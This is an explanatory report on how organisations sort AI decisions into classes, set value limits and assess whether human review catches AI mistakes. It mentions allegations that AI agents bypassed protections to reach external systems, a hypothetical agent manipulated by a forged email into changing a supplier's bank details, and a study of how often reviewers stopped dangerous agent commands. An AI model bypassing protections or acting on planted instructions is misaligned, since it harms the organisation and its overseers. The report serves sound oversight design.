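# Which Decisions an Organisation May Leave to AI: Decision Classes, Value Limits and the Removal of Human Review

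## What it means for an organisation to let AI decide

Businesses and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks that end in an action, such as paying an invoice, refunding a customer or closing an account. Most older business software carried out instructions that employees had worked out in full, and the first chatbots produced text for someone to read. When a system decides a case and then acts on the decision, managers have to ask how much it may do without someone else's approval. They used to ask this mainly about staff, and many proposals for governing AI draw on organisations' long experience with the question.

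### How organisations delegate to people

The directors of a large company cannot approve every purchase, so the company delegates decision rights. A decision right is the recognised authority, within an organisation, to make a given kind of decision. It usually comes with an approval limit, which is the largest sum the holder of a post may approve. In customer service, for example, a team leader may grant refunds of up to €200 and the head of the department up to €5,000, while larger claims go to someone more senior. Some decisions, such as selling a subsidiary or replacing the chief executive, stay with the board whatever the sum. Company lawyers call these reserved matters. Where fraud or a costly mistake is likely, many organisations also require a second person to sign, so the clerk who enters a supplier's new bank details cannot release the first payment to that account.

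Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that managers delegate because their own attention, expertise and information are limited. They gain the use of another person's competence and give up some direct control. Responsibility remains but is spread over more people. The delegated authority has a defined scope, and whoever granted it can change or revoke it.

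An approval limit is a poor guide to skill. A team leader with a €200 limit may be able to judge a €2,000 claim but has no right to grant it, while a new finance director can approve large payments on the first morning, before any colleague has seen the director's work. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, applies this distinction to AI with the phrase "Capability is not authority". Good test results show that a system can produce a useful output, but not whether the organisation is prepared to let that output change a record, commit the company or move money. Holmström proposes a written authorisation for each workflow, a "delegation contract", which sets out what the AI may do, what evidence it needs first, when it must stop, who answers for it and how the organisation can withdraw the permission. The most hazardous case in this scheme is a capable system without written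 terms, because its usefulness tempts managers to give it more to do.

An AI's authority also has a technical side. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, distinguishes an AI's action-space (the tools it can use and what it is permitted to do with them) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps towards a goal). The two can vary independently. For example, a system that can read and change every customer record but needs a person's approval at each step has a large action-space and low autonomy.

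The framework also offers a rule of thumb that nobody should give an AI more permissions than they hold themselves. A team leader with a €200 refund limit, for example, could not set up an AI with a limit of €1,000. The risk of dismissal is much of what keeps employees within their authority, but it does not deter software. IMDA therefore prefers access controls, which make a forbidden tool unavailable, to written instructions that tell the AI not to use it.

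### What counts as a decision

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. A computer can therefore produce an outcome without making a decision. For example, when a business chooses which payment cards it accepts and its system accepts or rejects cards accordingly, a human has made the decision and the system only applies it. In another example, a lettings platform's system analyses an applicant's letting history, ratings from earlier landlords, payment behaviour and behavioural signals, then allows or prevents the lease of a high-value property. The regulator counts this result as a decision because the system has evaluated the person.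 The guidance dates from March 2026 and still appears to be a draft, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, lists the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The regulator drew this distinction for cases that involve personal information, but it works just as well for a supplier's invoice, because it shows an organisation where to look for the decision-maker. When a card is refused, somebody chose the rule and can defend or change it, whereas the lettings platform's system assessed the applicant before anyone there had.

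Many real rules combine a fixed threshold with a judgement by the system. Suppose a manager orders the lettings system to refuse every applicant whose risk score exceeds 70. A human chose the cut-off, but the system assesses each applicant to produce the score. By the regulator's reasoning, the system still makes the decision, since the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person. The same holds for an instruction such as "pay the invoice if the AI is 95% sure that it is genuine", because the AI still judges whether the invoice is genuine.

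Decisions also don't always come one at a time. In October 2026 the ICO asked organisations for evidence on how they use AI agents and set out its expectations, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises. One is that organisations examine a whole workflow, because a set of decisions can together have a significant effect on a person. An AI might mark a seller's parcels as late, lower the seller's rating and then move the listings to the last page of the search results. A manager who looked at any one of these steps would probably approve it, even though together they can put the seller out of business.

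### Four arrangements between people and AI

When an AI system makes decisions, an organisation can involve people at different points in the process. The table shows the main options for one small case, in which a buyer claims €30 for a damaged lamp.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | When a person comes in | The lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | Before the action, which the person carries out | The AI suggests a refund; a clerk decides and pays |
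| Review before action | Prepares the action and waits | Before the action, which the AI carries out after approval | The AI fills in the refund; a clerk approves; the AI pays |
| Monitoring | Acts without waiting | While the AI works | The AI pays; a supervisor watches and can stop it |
| Later audit | Acts without waiting | Afterwards, often on a sample | The AI pays; an auditor checks some of last month's refunds |

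Review before action is often called "human in the loop", and monitoring "human on the loop". Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend the first for medium- and high-risk systems and the second for low-risk systems. They add a third term, "human in command", for people's ultimate authority over an AI system. An organisation can keep that authority under any of the four arrangements, since somebody must still choose the arrangement and be able to end it.

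Advice and review before action can look the same on screen, because in both cases a clerk reads a proposal and clicks, but the AI's permissions differ. An AI that only advises has no access to the payment system, so a fault in the AI cannot move money by itself. Under review before action, the AI has that access, and preventing a faulty payment depends on the approval step working. It is a separate question whether a clerk who clicks through hundreds of proposals provides meaningful human involvement, as data protection law understands it.

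Monitoring is useful only if supervisors have time to intervene. A supervisor has hours to cancel a suspension that takes effect at midnight, but an instant bank transfer in the euro area reaches the payee within ten seconds. If an AI acts before its supervisors can intervene, the organisation is only auditing its decisions afterwards, even if its policy calls this monitoring. IMDA warns that agents decide so fast that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. It also warns that people who must approve or watch continuously grow tired of alerts and trust the system too readily.

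Few organisations will choose one arrangement for everything. IMDA describes a system that works alone and asks for approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. Holmström's middle tier, "conditional automation", works in a similar way: the AI acts if the evidence is complete and no warning sign appears, and otherwise passes the case to a person. This hand-over, called escalation, lets an organisation use two arrangements in one stream of work, with a rule to sort the cases. The rule matters a good deal, because a case that it fails to catch never reaches a person.

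In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, for remotely operated undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's gradings of AI autonomy to that scale. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the approach by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

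Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define a more recent scale by the role the user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the level is a choice, they vary only this role and hold constant the AI model, its tools and the user's request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the AI suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. When the user is a consultant, the AI draws up the plan, carries it out and asks for the user's preferences along the way. A very capable AI can therefore work under tight control, and a modest one can run alone on a simple task. The argument is sound for design, but an organisation with thousands of cases a day has less freedom than a designer with one user, because it may not have the staff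 for the stricter levels.

### Why AI agents made the question pressing

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, for example by sending messages or making payments. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the ICO's definition, which allows for agents that set their own intermediate objectives on the way to a larger goal. An employee who approves the goal may therefore not have seen or approved the steps.

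Authority can also pass to an agent without anyone deciding to grant it. Holmström illustrates this with a team that answers customers' billing questions. At first the agent looks up the account, drafts a reply and suggests where to send the case, and an employee does the rest. Then the employee gets a button that sends the draft in one click. The agent gains permission to edit case records, and later it handles a narrow class of "routine" tickets alone. Each change seems like a small convenience. By the end the agent writes to customers in the company's name, and there may be no document showing that a manager agreed to it. Holmström advises treating each increase in autonomy as a new authorisation, with its own evidence.

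The drift matters more because an AI that does one step well may do the neighbouring step less well. Holmström cites a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4. With it, the consultants worked faster and better on some tasks, but were less often correct on another that was just beyond the model's abilities, although the tasks looked alike to them. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and current models are far stronger, so the experiment is not evidence of where today's models are weak. It still seems right to infer that an AI's success at explaining invoices is weak evidence that it can handle a customer who asks about an invoice and mentions in the same message that they cannot pay it.

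Companies appear to be giving AI agents more autonomy. Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* cites a survey of large American firms by the research and news company PYMNTS. The share of chief information officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. A drop of 35 points in three months is steep enough to raise doubts about the sample or the wording of the question, though it is easier to believe that the share fell than that it fell by so much. The figures are also a year old.

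According to Legal 500, the ICO expects an agent's autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with approval thresholds proportionate to what the agent can do with personal data. The regulator has also made enquiries with some leading AI developers, following allegations that agents had bypassed protections and gained access to external systems. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. An organisation therefore has to state which workflows its people will oversee and which will run without oversight.

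### An invented marketplace

One hypothetical example is an online marketplace where independent sellers sell to the public. Its AI agent handles refunds to buyers, payments to the marketplace's own suppliers (such as warehouses and packaging firms) and the suspension of sellers it flags for possible rule-breaking. A seller earns €90 a day on the site.

| Decision | Cases per day | Amount per case | Total |
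|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 20,000 | €30 on average | €600,000 a day |
| Supplier payment | 200 | €8,000 on average | €1,600,000 a day |
| Seller suspension | 40 | €90 in lost earnings for each day it lasts | €3,600 for each day that all 40 last |

Refunds make up almost 99% of the cases and 27% of the money that the marketplace pays out. One supplier payment to the wrong account costs as much as 267 mistaken refunds. Suspensions are a tiny share of both the cases and the money. If each lasts a week, a day's batch of 40 costs the sellers €25,200 in total, about 4% of what the marketplace refunds in a day. But each seller loses €630, perhaps most of a household's income for that week, and the loss falls on somebody outside the company. Data protection law has special rules for decisions that affect a person this seriously.

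In some of these cases, the company has already made the decision. If it has ruled that every buyer gets a refund when the courier reports a parcel lost, the AI only applies that rule, as with the payment cards. A claim for a scratched lamp requires judgement if the buyer sends a photograph of the damage but has made a dozen similar claims this year, and so does nearly every suspected counterfeit. A supplier payment may or may not require judgement, depending on whether the invoice, the order and the delivery record match.

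The company cannot simply apply its staff approval limits to the AI. A clerk who settles 100 refunds a day at €30 pays out €3,000, and the length of the working day caps the damage a confused clerk can do. Under the same limit per refund, the AI pays out 200 times as much a day. If it misreads one courier's status code, it will repeat the mistake on every parcel that courier handles until somebody notices.

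The marketplace's managers therefore must decide three things. The first is which decisions the AI may make, and under which of the four arrangements. The second is the limits on each refund or payment and on the daily total. The third, if clerks approve refunds today, is what evidence about the AI's past decisions would justify letting them stop.

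## Sorting decisions into classes

The marketplace's agent handles more than 20,000 cases a day, so the managers cannot choose case by case which ones it may decide alone. They have to sort decisions into classes and write a rule for each. A decision class is a group of decisions that share one rule on how much the AI may do alone. Classes need not follow the company's departments. Two refunds may belong in different classes, and a small refund may belong in the same class as a change of delivery address.

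### What makes one decision riskier than another

Published schemes sort decisions mainly by five properties, combined in different ways. The most obvious is the size of the possible harm, which is easy to state when the company itself loses money. For example, a mistaken refund might cost €30 and a misdirected supplier payment €8,000. Managers have to estimate other harms, such as damage to the company's reputation.

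Reversibility is how far somebody can undo a decision. The marketplace can lift a seller's suspension with one click, but that doesn't bring back the sales the seller lost in the meantime. Managers should ask whether they can reverse the action and whether reversing it would repair the harm. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before anyone can reverse it. Buyers will probably complain if the AI wrongly refuses them a refund, but probably not if it wrongly grants one. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that use AI agents, recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions. It also advises organisations to start with work in which errors do little damage and have no lasting effect.

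A decision is ambiguous to the extent that the available data leave the answer open. If the courier's record shows that a parcel was lost, the buyer gets a refund, and there is little ambiguity. It may still be unclear whether a handbag is counterfeit after two experts have studied the photographs. Ambiguity differs from the AI's uncertainty. An AI can be confident about a handbag that experts disagree on, and unsure about a straightforward invoice because the scan is poor. A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person will therefore miss some ambiguous ones.

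It also matters who bears the harm. A company may choose to risk its own money to save time, but a seller who loses a week's income has not made that choice.

Finally, some decisions recur far more often than others. If the agent gets 1% of each kind wrong, it makes 200 mistaken refund decisions a day but only two wrong suspensions in five days. Errors in frequent decisions add up quickly, but managers can also spot them quickly, while rare decisions give managers little to learn from.

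### Ambiguity and risk at a telephone company

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, published in June 2026 by MIT CISR, a management research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts decisions by both ambiguity and risk. Risk covers how serious a mistake would be and how hard it would be to reverse. The paper draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Its main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

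| Class | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a process owner watches for patterns | An agent turns a marketer's request into a list of customers for a campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits; people handle exceptions | An agent upgrades a customer's plan or opens a support ticket |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Staff experiment with AI and judge the results | Agents produce ideas and content for marketing campaigns |
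| Strategic | High | High | Executives decide; AI supplies analysis and options | An agent recommends how to manage the network's use of power |

MIT CISR breaks a decision into framing, acting and learning, which people and AI can divide between them. Framing means defining the problem and what would count as success. Acting runs from gathering information to carrying out the chosen option, and learning means following the results and changing the system. In a strategic decision, executives keep the framing and learning, while AI supports the acting. In a routine decision, people do the framing in advance and AI can do much of the rest.

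Managers can use a decision's class to judge roughly how much to automate, but One New Zealand also has a rule for every class that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. Its managers use that rule to decide which customer requests an AI agent may handle alone and which need a person. Upgrading a plan and opening a support ticket are both consequential decisions in the matrix, but the rule affects only the upgrade because it involves a price. A firm limit on one outcome is easier to apply than a general label such as "high risk". The company can only aim to meet that limit, since neither software nor staff can guarantee that every customer will see the right price.

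Work can also move between classes as a company uses agents. Marketing staff at One New Zealand still check the customer lists before a campaign, although the matrix places that work in the class most suited to automation. They may give the agent more freedom as their confidence grows. Other marketing teams began by asking agents for campaign content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from beginning to end, which MIT CISR treats as a move from the exploratory class to the strategic one. A company that never revisited its classification of the first experiment would apply the wrong rule to the later campaigns.

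One New Zealand gives every agent a named business owner, who answers for its results, before putting it into use. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance leader working with the AI team built it and maintained it day to day. Because the owner is named, staff know who may tighten an agent's limits after a mistake.

The evidence for the matrix is thin. Interviews with executives can show how companies think about AI, but MIT CISR does not compare error rates between companies that use the matrix and those that don't. The account of One New Zealand includes material that the company approved. The company's agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in its app, but this figure measures how much work they do rather than how often they are right. The matrix is still useful because it separates clear but costly decisions from those that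 need judgement, which a simple scale from low to high risk would not do.

### A score for a whole system

Canada's federal government relies much less on a manager's overall impression. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire before it uses an automated decision system, and must publish the result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage of those points that a system receives determines which of four impact levels it is assigned.

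| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and easily reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and possibly ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person |

A human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before an amendment of 24 June 2025, the date given in the secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which proposed the new wording, kept this requirement. The secretariat's 2026 guidance confirms that human involvement still increases with the level, so the rule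 very probably remains in force.

The level also determines who must approve the system. Under the proposed wording, an assistant deputy minister (a senior civil servant) approves systems at Levels I and II, the head of the department approves those at Level III, and the Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) approves those at Level IV. Systems that could do more harm therefore need more senior approval, similar to how staff approval limits work in a company.

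The questionnaire covers much more than the gravity of the decision. Questions about the decision and its impact are worth 60 points, or 36% of the total. Questions about data are worth 55, and the rest concern the project, the system and the algorithm. A system that scored all 60 of the decision and impact points but nothing elsewhere would reach only Level II, about 26 points short of Level III. That is an extreme case, since a system with grave effects on people is likely to use sensitive data and score points for it. But a simple system that uses little data can receive a lower level than the gravity of its decisions would suggest.

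Safeguards can lower the level too. A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as audit trails and consultation. If a department scores at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. If the marketplace used the questionnaire for its suspension system and scored 90 risk points, it would have 53% of the maximum. That is Level III, so a person would have to decide each suspension. With 62 mitigation points, the company could reduce its risk score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum. That is Level II, so the AI could suspend sellers on its own. The deduction gives departments a reason to build safeguards, but it can also remove the requirement for a human decision, which is itself a safeguard.

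### What an agent can reach

Singapore's general AI governance framework of 2020 plots the probability of harm against its severity to help an organisation choose how closely people should be involved in a decision. Including probability is useful because a manager also wants to know how often mistakes will happen, and MIT CISR's risk axis covers only their consequences. But the organisation needs to choose a class before the system has run long enough for anyone to know the probability well.

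IMDA's January 2026 framework for AI agents gives more weight to an agent's action-space, meaning its tools and permissions. Two agents might decide the same €30 refunds equally well, but one can only issue refunds while the other can also edit suppliers' bank details. The 2020 matrix would put their refund decisions in the same cell. Under the newer approach, the second agent needs tighter control, because an agent that makes an error or is manipulated may do something that nobody listed among its decisions. IMDA's access controls and approval points are meant to limit that risk.

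The World Economic Forum notes that the Singaporean framework also varies its expectations with the setting in which an agent works. The Forum's own playbook has three settings: one organisation's internal systems, several organisations on a shared platform, and several platforms with no central authority. The marketplace can control the permissions of its own refund agent, but not those of a courier's agent with which the refund agent negotiates compensation.

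These schemes all grade how much control a decision needs, but none has a class for actions that an AI may never take. People decide in MIT CISR's strategic class and at Canada's Level IV, but AI may still help. The World Economic Forum adds such a class by asking organisations to mark every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. The marketplace might permit a refund, make a supplier payment conditional on approval, and prohibit the agent from changing its own payment limit. For each action with serious consequences, a register records why it matters, whether it is reversible, what check it needs, who approves it and where doubtful cases go.

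### The marketplace under each scheme

The schemes were written for different organisations, and the Canadian directive binds only federal institutions, but the marketplace's managers can apply each scheme's reasoning to their own decisions. In the table, the supplier's invoice matches the order and the delivery record, and the suspension lasts a week.

| Decision | MIT CISR | Canada's levels | Singapore, 2020 | Singapore, 2026 |
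|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 refund | Routine if the record is clear, exploratory if it isn't | Level I: AI may decide | Low severity: little need for a person | AI acts alone below a set amount |
| €8,000 supplier payment | Consequential: AI acts within limits | Probably Level I or II: AI may decide | High severity, low probability: monitoring may be enough | A person approves above a set amount |
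| Seller suspension | Exploratory or strategic, depending on whose loss counts | Level II or III | High severity and a real chance of error: a person approves | A critical point: a person approves |

The schemes nearly agree on refunds, but a doubtful refund fits awkwardly in MIT CISR's exploratory class. That class suits work such as asking AI for campaign ideas, where staff can discard the bad ones. When a buyer claims that a lamp arrived scratched, the clerk has to make one decision and can't generate ten to choose from.

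The schemes rate supplier payments differently because the schemes measure different losses. MIT CISR defines high risk by significant financial, operational or reputational impact, so sending €8,000 to the wrong account counts heavily. Canada's levels concern effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the environment. If the marketplace pays a fraudster, it still owes the supplier, so the marketplace bears most of the loss and the supplier is paid late. Canada's questionnaire gives the marketplace's loss little weight because it was designed to protect the public.

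Suspensions present the reverse problem. A week's suspension costs the seller €630, while the marketplace loses only its commission on the missing sales. A manager who reads "financial impact" as impact on the company could call this a low-risk decision and place it in the exploratory class. Another manager, applying the same matrix in equally good faith, would count the seller's loss, place the decision in the strategic class and leave it to people.

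The Canadian levels cover the seller's loss, but its duration is open to interpretation. A week's suspension resembles Level II because it is short and the company can lift it. If the seller loses a good rating and regular customers with it, the effect may last for months and Level III fits better. The choice of level determines whether a person must make the decision.

The marketplace could avoid most of these disagreements by rating its own losses and other people's losses separately, and using the higher rating to set the class. Supplier payments would then be treated strictly because the company could lose money, and suspensions because sellers could lose income. In a single combined score, a small loss for the company can make a large loss for a seller look moderate.

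### Cases that the classes handle badly

Some harmful acts consist of steps that look harmless. Suppose an agent receives a convincing but forged email and changes a supplier's bank details. Three days later, a payment agent sends €8,000 to the new account because the invoice matches the order and the delivery record. A manager who classified the edit alone would let the AI do it, because editing a record takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

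The World Economic Forum recommends that organisations authorise linked agents as one system, because agents that each pass their own tests can still break the organisation's policies when they work together. It adds that when one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. An agent without permission to pay therefore can't make a payment through the payment agent. That rule would not prevent this fraud, since the payment agent acts on the due date without being asked, so the managers have to examine the whole route from the supplier's record to the bank transfer. Canadian departments face a similar demand, because under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even when an officer takes the final decision.

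Treating every step as severely as the worst possible result would take too much staff time, because people would have to approve each corrected telephone number. It is better to put the check at the last point where someone can still easily prevent the harm. In this case, a person could confirm new bank details with the supplier before the first payment to that account. Many organisations require a second signature from their clerks for the same purpose.

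Another difficulty is that a routine decision can have serious consequences for an unusual person. A buyer might request a €30 refund for a faulty wheelchair charger and be unable to afford another until the money arrives. The agent would treat this as an ordinary small refund. If one claim in 10,000 is like this, the agent will handle two a day, and they will barely change the average on which the class is based. Canada's questionnaire includes questions about people with disabilities and other groups, but it still produces one level for the whole system.

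The marketplace would do better to split the refund class by outcome than to move all refunds into a stricter class. The AI could grant a refund alone but would have to pass every proposed refusal to a person. If it proposes to refuse one claim in twenty, ten clerks can handle the 1,000 cases a day, at 100 cases each. This would be cheaper than having 200 clerks check every refund to find two buyers, both of whom a hurried clerk might overlook. The AI can also escalate any message that mentions illness, disability or lack of money. Neither rule helps a buyer who says nothing and waits too long for a refund, so the marketplace would also need an easy way for buyers to ask for a person.

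The classes are least reliable when an AI assigns them. *When Is a Decision Automated* describes an automated tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The level determined how closely officers examined each application, which can affect the result, even though officials could say that the tool did not decide visas. The practice remained unknown until 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory and opaque.

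The marketplace would have the same problem if its agent labelled each suspected seller "minor" or "serious" and sent only the serious cases to a person. Reviewers would not see a case wrongly labelled minor. The company might also find more violations among the sellers it examined more closely, then train the agent on those findings to flag similar sellers. To avoid this, managers can base the class on facts that the agent cannot alter, such as the type of action and the amount. The World Economic Forum accepts automatic checks based on fixed rules, but advises against relying on AI alone to guard a critical boundary. Where the agent must use judgement to sort cases, people should also examine a random sample of the cases it labels minor.

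### Subjective scores and convenient ones

A sceptic can object that this sorting only makes opinions look tidy. Managers will disagree about whether a loss is moderate or high, and a two-by-two matrix has no natural line between its halves. Canada's points make the procedure more consistent, since two departments that give the same answers get the same level, but someone still had to judge that the data questions should be worth 55 points and the impact questions 52. The secretariat's guidance does not report how often two teams reach the same level when they score a system independently.

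The marketplace could test this easily before adopting any scheme by having two managers independently classify the same fifty past decisions. If they disagree about eight suspensions, the company has found eight cases that its definitions don't settle. It can then add examples to the definitions or put that kind of decision in the stricter class. Some disagreement will remain, but an organisation without written classes has the same disagreements, hidden in the permissions that individual teams give their agents.

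The sceptic's other objection is that a manager who wants to automate has reason to choose a lower class, which brings fewer checks and easier approval. In Canada, a department that moves a system from Level III to Level II no longer needs a person to take each final decision. The scoring instructions make this somewhat easier, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This rule is prudent for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one. A company that borrows the questionnaire should reverse the rule for risk questions and assume the higher risk until it knows the answer.

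Staff can also choose too low a class by mistake. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a report on recruitment from the UK's data protection regulator found that many employers believed their tools only supported decisions, when in practice the tools were making them without meaningful human involvement. An audit of the employers' paperwork might have missed this, so a check on classification has to include how people use the system.

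Canada relies partly on outsiders to check the scores. Departments must publish their assessments, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review projects at Levels II, III and IV. A department can therefore avoid review by understating a Level II system as Level I, but not by understating a Level III system as Level II, so the lowest boundary is the easiest to abuse. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into use and whenever its functions or scope change.

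A private company is unlikely to publish its scores, so it needs an internal check. The named owner answers for the agent's results but may also benefit from automation. If the head of customer service owns the refund agent and has promised to cut staff costs, that person should not choose the agent's class alone. The World Economic Forum requires both the deployment owner and a separate risk owner to approve the draft authorisation. The second approval adds little protection if the risk owner reports to the deployment owner, or if both receive a bonus for the same savings.

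## What counts as human review, and how often it catches mistakes

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at its two highest levels, and the marketplace might send every proposed refusal of a refund to a clerk. Both rules rely on the person noticing when the AI is wrong. The catch rate is the share of the AI's mistakes that a human reviewer notices and corrects. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 refusals a day and 50 of them are wrong. At a catch rate of 80%, 40 of those buyers get their refunds, but at 14% only seven do, for the same spending on clerks' wages. Regulators have described in detail the conditions a person needs to review a decision properly, but there are fewer measurements of catch rates, and they vary widely.

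### What regulators expect of a reviewer

UK and EU data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 lists five conditions for meaningful human involvement. The table applies them to suspending a seller.

| The reviewer should | At the marketplace |
|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | The clerk looks at the case before the listings disappear |
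| Be able to influence the outcome | The screen offers more than an "approve" button |
| Have the discretion and authority to change the decision | The clerk can clear a seller without asking a manager |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The clerk knows that the AI often mistakes old packaging for fake packaging |
| Take account of the relevant data and factors | The clerk sees the photographs and the seller's reply as well as the risk score |

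The reviewer should meet these conditions in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody is involved in the decisions they leave out. If staff examine four of the day's 40 suspensions, the other 36 remain solely automated. Spot checks can still show managers how often the AI makes mistakes.

The person also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Of the four arrangements between people and AI, only advice and review before action clearly allow this. Monitoring would qualify only if the supervisor assessed each suspension before it took effect, which would make it review before action. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as involvement. In the regulator's quite modest example of sufficient involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the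 data before deciding to issue a warning.

The guidance still appears to be a draft, so these conditions may change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the regulator had expected to publish the final text in summer 2026, with a statutory code to follow in 2027 at the earliest.

The Dutch data protection authority pays more attention to reviewers' working conditions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, groups its questions under people, technology, process and governance. Reviewers should be able to use information that the algorithm lacks. For example, software might flag a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, when a manager would remember that the employee had a dental appointment. Reviewers also need enough time, though the draft sets no minimum because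 the right amount depends on the decision. The authority warns against daily targets and against instructions that favour the organisation, such as telling an insurer's reviewers not to decide for policyholders too often. The final version, announced in July in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), keeps the four headings.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems and is addressed mainly to the companies that build them. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to:

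- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so an organisation could satisfy it with monitoring and still be making solely automated decisions under data protection law. But for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum share of mistakes an overseer must catch, and an overseer can have every ability it lists and still miss most of them.

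The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, states in a checklist (EDPS, 2026) that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design, and recommends more formal and robust processes where the risk to people is high. Its earlier *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) examined common misconceptions. One of them, as summarised in Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), is that systems reliably hand control to people in unusual situations. Most systems can't detect their own limits well enough to do that.

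### Reviewers who see too little or dare too little

Human review can fail without anyone intending it. The ICO's report on recruitment found that many employers mistook automated decisions for mere decision support. According to Inside Privacy, the regulator drew on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a hiring manager reviews only the candidates on an automated shortlist. If software reduces 400 applications to 20 and the manager reads only those 20, however carefully, the manager has reviewed none of the 380 rejections.

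The regulator also objects when an employer reviews some candidates but not others at the same stage. It wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were probably breaking the rules, and they agreed to follow its recommendations. Its main finding, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Thirty volunteers can't show how common the problem is across the country, although employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

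The marketplace avoids the shortlist problem if its AI sends every proposed refusal to a clerk, because the clerks then see every case in which the buyer could lose.

Reviewers who see the right cases may still be afraid to disagree with the AI. The Dutch draft cites research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022) on Polish employment offices, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff could correct a profile but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. A company creates the same pressure if its clerks must write a justification to overrule the AI but can agree with one click. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises that reviewers be able to justify either choice.

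### How often people stopped a dangerous command

The largest recent measurement comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 the company replaced most of these requests with an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the study the company used to justify the change.

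A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

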